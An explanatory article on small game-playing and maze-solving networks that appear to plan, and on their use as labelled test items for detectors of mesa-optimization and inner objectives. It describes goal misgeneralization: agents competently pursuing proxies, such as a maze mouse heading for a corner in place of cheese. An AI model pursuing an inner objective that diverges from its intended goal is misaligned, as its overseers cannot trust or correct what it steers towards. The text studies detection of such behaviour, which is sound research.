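# Maze, Sokoban and chess networks that learned to plan, and their use in testing methods that detect inner objectives

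## What it means for a network to plan, and what a test for it needs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable settings called weights. Engineers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network runs, and usually nobody knows what it is. In a few cases, researchers have examined a network's internals and found signs of planning, in the form of numbers that represent moves it has yet to make. The best-studied of these networks solve mazes, push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, or choose chess moves, and nobody gave them a planning algorithm.

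These networks are small and play games, so the interest in them is mostly indirect. A network that plans must plan towards a goal, which may not be the one its makers intended. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the research aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and to identify its true goal. A *detector* is any method that attempts either task or tries to establish whether a network plans at all.

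If a detector reports that a network searches over possible routes and prefers short ones, nobody can check that answer without understanding the network. The detector therefore needs to be tested first on networks with known answers, just as a laboratory first runs a new blood test on samples from patients whose diagnosis is settled, some of them ill and some healthy. A *labelled test item* is a network that comes with a known answer and the evidence for it. A *negative control* is a network known to lack the property, the counterpart of the healthy patient. Without negative controls, a detector that always answered "yes, it plans" would get full marks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, raises a similar concern, that many of these methods have never been adequately compared with baselines as simple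 as random activations.

### Optimizers and what they optimize for

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights for ones that score well. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word that the paper glosses as "below".

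The definition concerns what happens inside a system and deliberately ignores how the system behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the optimizing and nothing in the cap compares ways of keeping water in. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either. They also mention TreeQN, a game-playing agent that is an optimizer because its designers built a tree search into it. The hard cases are systems without a built-in search, where training may or may not have produced one.

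In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger himself called optimization notoriously difficult to define and described the paper's definition as a very mechanistic one. According to a footnote in the paper, search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether to call it a mesa-optimizer.

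A network's objective is separate from its search, and the way training works explains why that objective can differ from the intended one. In *reinforcement learning*, the usual way to train a game-playing agent, the network receives an observation, outputs an action and gets back a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a higher total reward become more likely. Some networks learn from labelled examples instead, with agreement with the labels taking the place of reward. The term *training reward*, or training signal, covers both.

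Reward shapes a network's weights during training, but the finished network computes its actions from its observations and weights. The network's *inner objective* is what that computation steers towards, and it is not guaranteed to match the reward. For example, a dog might get a treat whenever it lies down in its basket, which always stands beside the radiator. After a month, the dog goes there on command. It may have learned to seek the basket or the warm patch of floor, and watching it won't show which unless someone moves the basket.

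Hubinger and colleagues give an example with a maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and the doors in every training maze are red. An objective of "1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise" would give the same values throughout training, so the reward cannot distinguish the two objectives. If the trained network is then put into mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit in new situations of an objective that matched the intended one only during training.

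A network could do this without any search, using well-tuned reflexes that move it towards red things. "Inner objective" is therefore a broader term than the 2019 paper's "mesa-objective", which only optimizers have.

### Plans, look-ahead and search

People use "planning" for several things that, in practice, can occur without one another. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. It defines a *plan* as a sequence of future actions, a_t for all times t after the present, which is a very easy definition to meet.

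A *causal plan representation* is more demanding. Let z_t be the network's internal state at time t, let s_k be a situation that might arise at some later time k, and let m be a simple model, such as a logistic regression. The network represents its plan causally if two conditions hold:

- Prediction: m can work out from z_t what the agent will do in the later situation, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average.
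- Causality: the match survives tampering. If a researcher changes z_t so that m now gives a different action, the agent goes on to take that different action.

In the same paper, *search* means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The network must explicitly represent competing plans and select among them.

*Look-ahead* lies between the two. It means using information about future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the network compares alternatives. The term fits *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied how a chess network handles a single line of play. The paper lists as a limitation that it did not test whether the network compares several lines, and it suggests the word "search" for such comparison.

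An invented example shows how a network can have each of these without the next. A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. It can reach its charger by going left, up, up, or by taking a longer route through the right-hand corridor. Four different networks could steer the robot, and on this map all four would move it left, up, up.

- A reflex network has rules along the lines of "at the fork, turn left" and "in a corridor, go up". One of its internal numbers happens to track the move after next, so an observer can read off the plan, but nothing in the network makes use of that number. Change it and the robot drives exactly as before. There is a plan and no causal representation of it.
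- A routine network recognises the fork, loads a stored list ("left, up, up") and works through it. Change the second entry to "down" and the robot goes down at that point, so the representation is causal. The later entries have no bearing on the first move, though. Scramble them all and the robot still turns left. There is no look-ahead.
- A single-route network traces the left corridor forward, step by step, in its internal state, and the arrival at the charger is what tips the first move towards "left". Edit the traced route so that it ends at a wall and the robot no longer turns left. At no point does the network work out the right-hand corridor. It looks ahead and does not search.
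- A two-route network traces both corridors, gives each a score and takes the better one. That is search, and if the scores come from an objective explicitly represented inside the network, it is a mesa-optimizer.

Blocking the left corridor would reveal some of the differences between the networks. The reflex and routine networks would run into the obstacle, the single-route network would stay at the fork, and the two-route network would go right. But this is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because a reflex network trained on enough blocked corridors could also learn the rule "if left is blocked, go right". A large enough set of rules can produce behaviour that looks like search, so showing that a network plans requires examining its internals.

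The definitions also do not clearly settle whether a network is planning if it forms one route, finds an obstacle in the way, discards that route and forms another. Such a network never has two plans to compare at the same time. But depth-first search also follows only one route at a time and backs up when it fails, and programmers readily call that search.

### Reading activations and editing them

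A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes between its input and output. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a given piece of information from them. The idea of linear probes goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). To probe for future actions, a researcher records the activations over many games and notes what the agent went on to do. The researcher then fits a formula of the form "prediction = W·h + b", where h is the activations and W and b are the probe's weights, and tests it on games not used for fitting.

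A high probe score shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, in that order. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but replacing the 5 in that unit with any other number leaves the output at 9.

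That network was invented as an illustration, but trained networks also encode information they don't need for their task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, describes experiments in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not have helped with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting networks.

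A flexible enough probe can also memorise its own training examples, so that its score reflects the probe more than the network. One remedy that Belinkov discusses is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and to subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do better on this measure than more complex ones. Another remedy is to fit the probe to a network with random weights, which is an easy negative control to run. Jenner and colleagues did this with an untrained copy of their chess network, and the probe mostly failed. This control matters even more for ambitious detectors, because Barez and colleagues report a recent result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any algorithm the researcher chooses.

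To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's activations or weights, and observe the effect on its behaviour. The bluntest kind is *ablation*, in which they set part of the network to zero, or to its average value, and see what the network can no longer do.

*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the network on an original input and a slightly altered one, such as a chess position and the same position with one piece moved, then repeats the original run with a single activation copied from the altered run. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information that differed between the two inputs and that the network needed. If the inputs have little in common, nearly every activation differs, and a large effect doesn't show which difference mattered.

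A probe can also guide the edit. Suppose a linear probe reads a property along a direction w. Subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²)w from the activations h erases what the probe was reading, a technique known as amnesic probing. Taufeeque and colleagues went the other way and wrote information in. With p as the probe's direction, they replaced h by

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

which is the smallest change that brings the probe's reading up to at least a chosen level α.

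Their Sokoban results show how large the gap can be between what a probe can read from a trained network and what the network uses. One probe predicted which box the agent would push next with an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100 (F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms). When the researchers used that probe to write a different box into the network, the agent's actions changed to match in 5.5% of cases on average, and in about 15% by the most generous count.

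A network may use a piece of information even if editing it doesn't change the network's behaviour. It may hold a second copy elsewhere, or the edit may have missed the part the network relies on. Barez and colleagues note that, in amnesic probing, unchanged performance after an erasure does not prove that the network didn't use the erased information. A change in behaviour is not enough evidence either, because a strong enough edit will disrupt almost any network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that large values of α could make their agent act at random. So the behaviour has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts, and an ablation should do more damage than removing randomly chosen parts of the same size.

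Goals are harder to probe for than moves because they are harder to label. A researcher can label future moves by letting the game continue, but would have to know an inner objective already to label it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

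### Four questions for every network

With these terms and tools in hand, the same four questions apply to every network in the maze, Sokoban and chess cases.

1. Does it represent its future actions? A probe suggests an answer, and an intervention that changes the later moves in the predicted way confirms it.
2. Does it compare alternatives? Finding traces of two routes in the activations is only a start. The evidence should also show that the network evaluates both and that the evaluation decides between them, so that raising the loser's value by an edit makes it win.
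3. What does it aim at? Here one wants situations that pull the candidate objectives apart, like moving the dog's basket, or better still a part of the network that represents the objective and that researchers can edit. Behaviour by itself yields only what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, the goal that a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has one of those, namely to behave like a bottle cap.
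4. Does that differ from the training reward? The researchers wrote the reward or chose the labels, so that side of the comparison is on record. A difference need not be sinister. A network might learn to solve puzzles and simply fail to absorb a small penalty for slowness. Nor does search imply a difference, since a mesa-optimizer can have exactly the objective that its makers wanted.

A network is *partially known* when some of these answers rest on solid evidence and others do not. The Sokoban network is an example. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues presented strong evidence that it represents its plan causally, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, presented the same network as a mesa-optimizer with an internal value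 function that differs from the training reward in benign ways. The later paper kept the answer about future actions but dropped the answer about search, or at least described it very differently. A tester could fairly mark a detector wrong for missing this network's plan. If the detector reported no search, it would be much less clear whether the detector or the label was wrong.

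## The maze agent trained with cheese in the top-right corner

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with a trained agent, following a later proposal by Hubinger. In their maze, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, and the reward coincided with a location rather than a colour. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. After training, the researchers put the cheese elsewhere and watched where the mouse went.

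### Training the mouse

Langosco and colleagues adapted a maze game from Procgen, a suite of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. The walls are random, but exactly one route connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The only reward is 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

At every step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each move (up, down, left, right or stay put). Most of the computation happens in fifteen convolutional layers. A *convolutional layer* slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a *channel*, that records how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each place. The network has 3.5 million weights. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current picture alone. The researchers trained it for 200 million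 steps on 100,000 mazes with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In the main experiment, the cheese was always exactly in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers then placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained a series of agents whose cheese could be anywhere in a square region at the corner, with side lengths from 1 to 16. Most later work on how these networks work internally studies the agent trained with the 5×5 region. This agent is easy to confuse with the one from the main experiment, but it behaves rather differently.

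Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test to distinguish an agent that goes skilfully to the wrong place from one that gets lost. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new situation. Then p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is following a simple input-output rule, averaged over many such rules, which the paper calls devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

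The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the researchers tried it in a plain 20×20 grid, with scripted walks that imitate the mouse. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that walks to the old goal position were goal-directed. But the devices in this comparison reacted only to the type of cell directly in front of them, so the result excludes crude reflexes but not a large set of good rules.

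### Widening the cheese region

As the training region grew, the agents did better in mazes with randomly placed cheese, but Langosco and colleagues were surprised that the corner continued to attract them until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later tested the agents trained with regions up to 15×15. Those trained with 1×1 and 2×2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Agents trained with larger regions sometimes did, but they were less likely to reach the cheese the farther it was from the corner, for every region size from 3×3 to 15×15.

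The agent's behaviour is likely to change once the cheese region is larger than one square. If the cheese is always in the corner square, going to the corner earns exactly as much reward as going to the cheese. In a 5×5 region, a mouse that has reached the region still has to find the cheese. A commenter made this point under an earlier blog post about the 5×5 agent by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. To collect full reward in training, the 5×5 agent therefore had to respond to the cheese as well as the corner, at least at close range.

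How much training variety is needed to prevent the problem seems to depend on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. These agents learned to run to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere. The 5×5 region used to train the maze agent also spans 20% of each side of the largest mazes, which are 25×25, yet that agent still fails to reach the cheese in many mazes.

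*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the task under the name "Cheese in the corner", using mazes of a fixed size with randomly placed blocks instead of the original layouts. It also trained new agents, so it doesn't add to what is known about how the 2021 networks work internally.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The 5×5 agent reaches the cheese in most mazes, contrary to the usual summary that the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that offered a choice between the two, dropping those with cheese inside the 5×5 region or on the way to the corner. In the remaining mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the *decision square*. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

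An agent can reach an object without pursuing it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which re-examined another of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches a goal object before time runs out. But its simplified mazes were 5×5, and chance should matter less in larger ones.

Mini and colleagues then asked which features of a maze predict the outcome. They tried eleven, mostly distances between landmarks, and six of these did better individually than always predicting "cheese". Many of the six are strongly correlated, which can make the coefficients in a regression meaningless, even in sign. The researchers therefore refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three variables whose signs never flipped. With p as the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the final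 model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405·x₁ − 0.577·x₂ − 0.516·x₃,

where the x's are the distances in the table. (They must be rescaled, since raw numbers of squares would make p almost zero in nearly every maze.)

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy if the model omits it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| x₂: decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
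| x₃: decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three, the model predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. It makes just over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent chooses its moves at random, according to the probabilities it outputs.

The number of steps to the cheese (x₂) ought to matter, since training discounts later rewards slightly. Because the mouse can't walk through walls, straight-line distance (x₃) should have no effect of its own, so Mini and colleagues take the effect they found as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit. This is the least certain of the three effects, because omitting x₃ lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point and its correlation with x₂ is 0.886. In their smaller regressions on the thirteen agents with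 regions from 3×3 to 15×15, the coefficient for x₃ was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one.

The distance between the cheese and the corner is a much more robust predictor. Turner and colleagues describe one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Their regression had a fourth variable, the distance from the decision square to the corner, but they could not explain the sign of its coefficient. A reader warned them about correlated predictors, and the later analysis dropped that variable.

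### Channels that follow the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around the maze and inspected the grids by eye. In eleven channels, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. Of these, they studied channel 55 the most.

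If these channels carry only the cheese's position, overwriting them with values from another maze should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both. Across 200 mazes, patching under this condition changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the other maze had its cheese in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but apparently carry a little other information too.

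A second measure gives weaker support. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, patching the eleven channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese placed at random. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Only the selected channels seem to depend on where the cheese is, but patching them had a larger effect than patching random channels even with the cheese in the same place, where little effect was expected. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels, and that averaging over all squares obscures large changes at a few important ones.

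Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also inspected channels in an intermediate layer of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. They saw none that was active only at the cheese. They checked only one maze, by eye, so this is weak evidence against the patching results, but it does show that the choice of layer matters a lot.

Channels that respond to only one object may also be specific to games with only one object to reach. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller network trained on another Procgen game, in which the agent has to collect three coloured keys in order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. In a test maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the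 time. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first in 94% of runs. The thesis acknowledges that such edits may exploit a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, editing that channel should make the mouse act as if the cheese were somewhere else. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and set the one corresponding activation in the channel to +5.5. The mouse often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese, but it was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

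To measure this, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct route to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean,

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · π_t)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps and π_i the probability of the i-th correct move. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all possible target squares when they edited channel 55 alone. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value in each, raised it to 0.695.

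These values of P can't be converted into success rates. On a 20-step route with a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would walk straight to the target about once in 6,000 attempts, but it could also hesitate or stray and still arrive. When asked for success rates in the largest mazes, Turner guessed about 50% for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right one, and added that he hadn't run the statistics.

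Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit did. The network must therefore also represent the cheese outside the eleven channels.

### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit works on all 32,768 activations at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference:

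v = h(maze with cheese) − h(maze without cheese).

They call v the *cheese vector* and subtracted the same v from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, this gives the activations for the maze without cheese, by definition. Elsewhere it may not, because v was computed from an image with the mouse at the starting square.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting v made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made it move incoherently, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the network. Adding v didn't change how often the mouse went for the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

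These results suggest that subtracting v hides the cheese from the mouse. The mouse wouldn't go to cheese it can't see, and a stronger signal wouldn't change its behavior if it already sees the cheese. In all but a few of the examples Mini and colleagues show, the edited network behaved just as the original does in a maze without cheese.

They also made a vector for the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could get farther into the top right, then took the difference between the network's activations on the altered and original mazes. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, so the two influences are at least partly separable.

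### What the mouse is after

Mini and colleagues say the eleven channels represent a goal. A reader of the earlier blog post objected that channel 55 might just encode a belief about where the cheese is, so that moving the cheese changes the belief and the mouse acts on it. The team replied that a motivation has to consist of ordinary computations somewhere, and that different cheese channels seem to encourage pursuit under slightly different conditions.

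The objection seems right about what the edits establish. The edited mouse sometimes passes up the false cheese position, just as the unedited mouse sometimes passes up real cheese. When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from mazes with cheese far from the corner, the mouse tended to ignore that cheese too. This would be expected if the edits changed the apparent position of the cheese but not the part of the network that determines whether the mouse makes a detour for it. That part would be the better candidate for an inner objective, and these experiments did not isolate it.

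Several descriptions of the agent's objective remain possible. One is that it heads for the top-right corner, but this fits only some of the behavior. It fits the agents trained with the smallest regions and explains where the 5×5 agent goes when there is no cheese. In one maze without cheese, Trim and Grayston found that their network put more than 80% of its probability on moving up. To check that it didn't just favor moving up, they built a maze where the way to the corner led left, and it chose left with a probability of 96%. However, the 5×5 agent takes the cheese in most mazes where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner, and without cheese it often stops short of the corner itself.

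The idea that the mouse wants the cheese explains those choices and its near-perfect record when the cheese is inside the 5×5 region. It doesn't explain why the mouse can be three squares from the cheese and walk away to the corner. The mouse might go to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. Trim and Grayston tested this by placing the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left. The network gave the move towards the cheese a probability of less than 10%, which is evidence against this explanation, though it comes from only one hand-made maze.

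Mini and colleagues favour a third description, in which the network has several goals and the situation determines which one prevails. The regression supports this, as does the finding that researchers can strengthen the pull of the corner and remove the pull of the cheese separately. But this description may still be too simple. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed as exceptions the mazes where the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the mouse's goals are richer than any combination of the two.

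A 2023 blog post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, goes further, suggesting that the agent may have no single objective. It finds many channels in the last convolutional layer of the 5×5 agent that amount to "go up" or "go right". Channel 121, for example, has high values when the path to the cheese leads up. It is very reliable when the cheese is in the 5×5 region, but when the cheese is elsewhere, it often indicates the path to the top-right corner instead, and the mouse follows it. In a test on 1,000 mazes, changing the channel's values raised the share in which the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52%. The post hypothesizes that each of many such components favours a move and that the final layers add up their contributions.

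These last two descriptions are hard to tell apart by watching the mouse. One can also always write a single objective that reproduces the behaviour, such as "reach the cheese, which is worth less the farther it lies from the corner". Evidence from inside the network could favour one of these descriptions. For instance, part of the network might compute that worth, and editing that part might change the mouse's choice without changing where the network represents the cheese. The 5×5 agent's steering demonstrably differs from its training reward, which was given for reaching the cheese wherever it lay, but nobody can yet state its inner objective with confidence.

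A network's own estimate of future reward can be a misleading guide to its goal. Like the CoinRun agents, the maze agents have two outputs, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had learned different proxies, so a prediction of the agent's behaviour based on the critic would have been wrong.

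### Whether it plans

Nobody has shown that this network plans or searches. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and the later studies of the 5×5 agent don't demonstrate it either. The cheese channels represent a place the mouse may go to, but no sequence of moves for getting there. Channel 121 concerns only the next move. None of these experiments reads a later move from the activations and edits it, which would be necessary to show that the network represents a plan that affects its behavior. They also don't find two candidate routes with values attached.

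The network clearly does more than steer towards the top right, since it gets through winding mazes without running into dead ends. But this isn't evidence of search, because the mazes have only one route between any two squares, so there are no alternative routes to compare. A local rule that fills in dead ends square by square would reveal the route, and stacked convolutional layers are well suited to rules like this. Whether the network uses such a rule is unknown.

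The thesis on the key-collecting agent comes a little closer, because it includes probes for the direction of movement. Their accuracy rose from about 25%, which is chance level, in the first layer to 67.3% in one of the last. The thesis calls this later stage "navigation planning", but these probes decode only one move, and a network that reacts without planning must also represent its next move.

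One reader of Turner and colleagues' post suggested using the cheese vector to find where planning starts. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would obviously make the agent ignore it, and subtracting the cheese vector in later layers should have the same effect for as long as the network is only decoding the picture. The layer where this stops working would be where the network begins to work out its moves. The experiment would be easy to run, but it would only locate the step from "the cheese is here" to "go up", which a network can take without considering any move beyond the next.

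## Maze solvers that improve when they compute for longer

Nobody knows whether the cheese-seeking agent finds its way by filling in dead ends, but another maze network gives almost exactly the answers that this method would. It belongs to a family built to test whether networks trained on small problems can solve larger ones when given more computing time. These networks take in a picture of the maze and output a second picture with the route marked, instead of moving through the maze. They learn from solved examples rather than from rewards.

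### Training on small mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, with black walls, white passages, a red start and a green goal. The label for each maze is a grid with ones along the shortest path and zeros elsewhere. The network scores every pixel for whether it lies on the path, and training brings those scores closer to the label. A test answer counts as correct only if it matches the path exactly.

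The networks are *recurrent*, meaning they run the same block of four convolutional layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input. Each pass is an *iteration*. Because every iteration uses the same weights, researchers can run more iterations after training than during it. Large mazes need more iterations because each filter covers only a pixel and its immediate neighbours, so information crosses just a few pixels per iteration.

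Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% when given five extra iterations at test time. Ordinary networks, whose layers each have their own weights, solved 22.5% with 44 layers, compared with 29.7% for recurrent networks of the same depth. Ordinary networks also have no block to repeat, so they can't run extra iterations at test time.

Running such a network for too long can ruin an answer it already had, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it:

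- *Recall* feeds the original picture into the block at every iteration, so the problem can't fade from the network's internal state.
- *Progressive loss* runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution in a random number of further iterations.

The complete training score is

L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive,

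where L_full is the error after a full run of 30 iterations. For mazes, α = 0.01 worked best. The random starting points discourage the network from learning steps that work only at, say, iteration five, and favour one step that helps at any stage.

Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with both recall and progressive loss solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without progressive loss they solved 83%, and without recall they failed at this size. The networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. Bansal and colleagues show one 801×801 maze that took 20,000 iterations. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), networks with as few as 9,000 weights solve about 99% of 30×30 mazes, although they were also trained on mazes of that size.

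Bansal and colleagues then interfered with networks that had already solved a maze. When they set the whole internal state to zero after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, it returned to the solution for the maze in its input picture. It also corrected its route within a few iterations after they moved the goal two steps closer to the start. So the answer depends on the input picture, and the network can reach it from almost any internal state.

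### Filling dead ends

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes. He then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations to see what it does in them. The mazes, like the cheese-seeking agent's, contain no loops, so the network never has to find the shorter of two routes.

From the plots, he inferred roughly the following algorithm. The network first marks the start and goal as "on the route" and every dead end as "off the route". It then marks each remaining square once all but one of that square's neighbours have marks, choosing "on" if any of those neighbours is "on" and "off" otherwise.

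For example, a maze might have a main corridor S–A–B–C–G, running from the start S to the goal G. A side passage leads from A to D and then to E, where it ends. Another leads from C to F, where it forks. One arm of the fork is a single square, H, and the other is two squares, J and then K.

| Step | New "off" marks | New "on" marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, H, K | S, G |
| 2 | D, J | none |
| 3 | F | A |
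| 4 | none | B, C |

F stays blank at step 2 because two of its neighbours, J and C, are still blank. C stays blank until step 4 because the route could still lead through F. At the end, the "on" squares S, A, B, C and G form the route. Longer side passages take more steps to fill, so larger mazes need more iterations.

Garriga-Alonso later learned that this is a known method called *dead-end filling*. The textbook version uses only the "off" marks and takes whatever remains as the route. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, a research plan on maze-solving networks, describes a recurrent network that appears to fill dead ends by discarding, at each step, the squares with only one remaining neighbour.

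Partway through, dead-end filling can look like search. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output after four iterations shows two routes leaving the start, and by iteration seven only the correct one is left. It would be natural to conclude that the network had compared two plans. But dead-end filling produces the same picture without comparing anything, because a side passage stays visible until the filling reaches its mouth. (The 2021 networks had neither recall nor progressive loss, so they may work differently.)

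Garriga-Alonso based his account on a series of pictures of one network's output and made no interventions. A later measurement fits his account. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reran a network released by Bansal and colleagues and recorded the iteration at which each pixel's answer last changed. The average was 6.2 in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. This is what one would expect if marks spread outwards from the dead ends, but many other step-by-step methods would give the same pattern.

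### Larger mazes, open starts and loops

If the network has learned dead-end filling, it should solve the mazes that dead-end filling solves and make the same mistakes on the rest. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested this on two existing networks. These were Bansal and colleagues' network, called DT-Net in this paper, and Anil and colleagues' PI-Net, which iterates until its internal state stops changing.

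Earlier tests had varied only the size of the maze. In training, the start had always been at a dead end and no maze had contained a loop. Knutson and colleagues also placed the start on squares with several exits and removed walls at random to create loops.

| Change to the test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Solves all, given 3,000 iterations | Nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse beyond 59×59 | Succeeds |
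| Start with several exits (9×9) | 72% | 94% | Succeeds |
| Loops | Accuracy falls steeply | Accuracy falls steeply | Fails |

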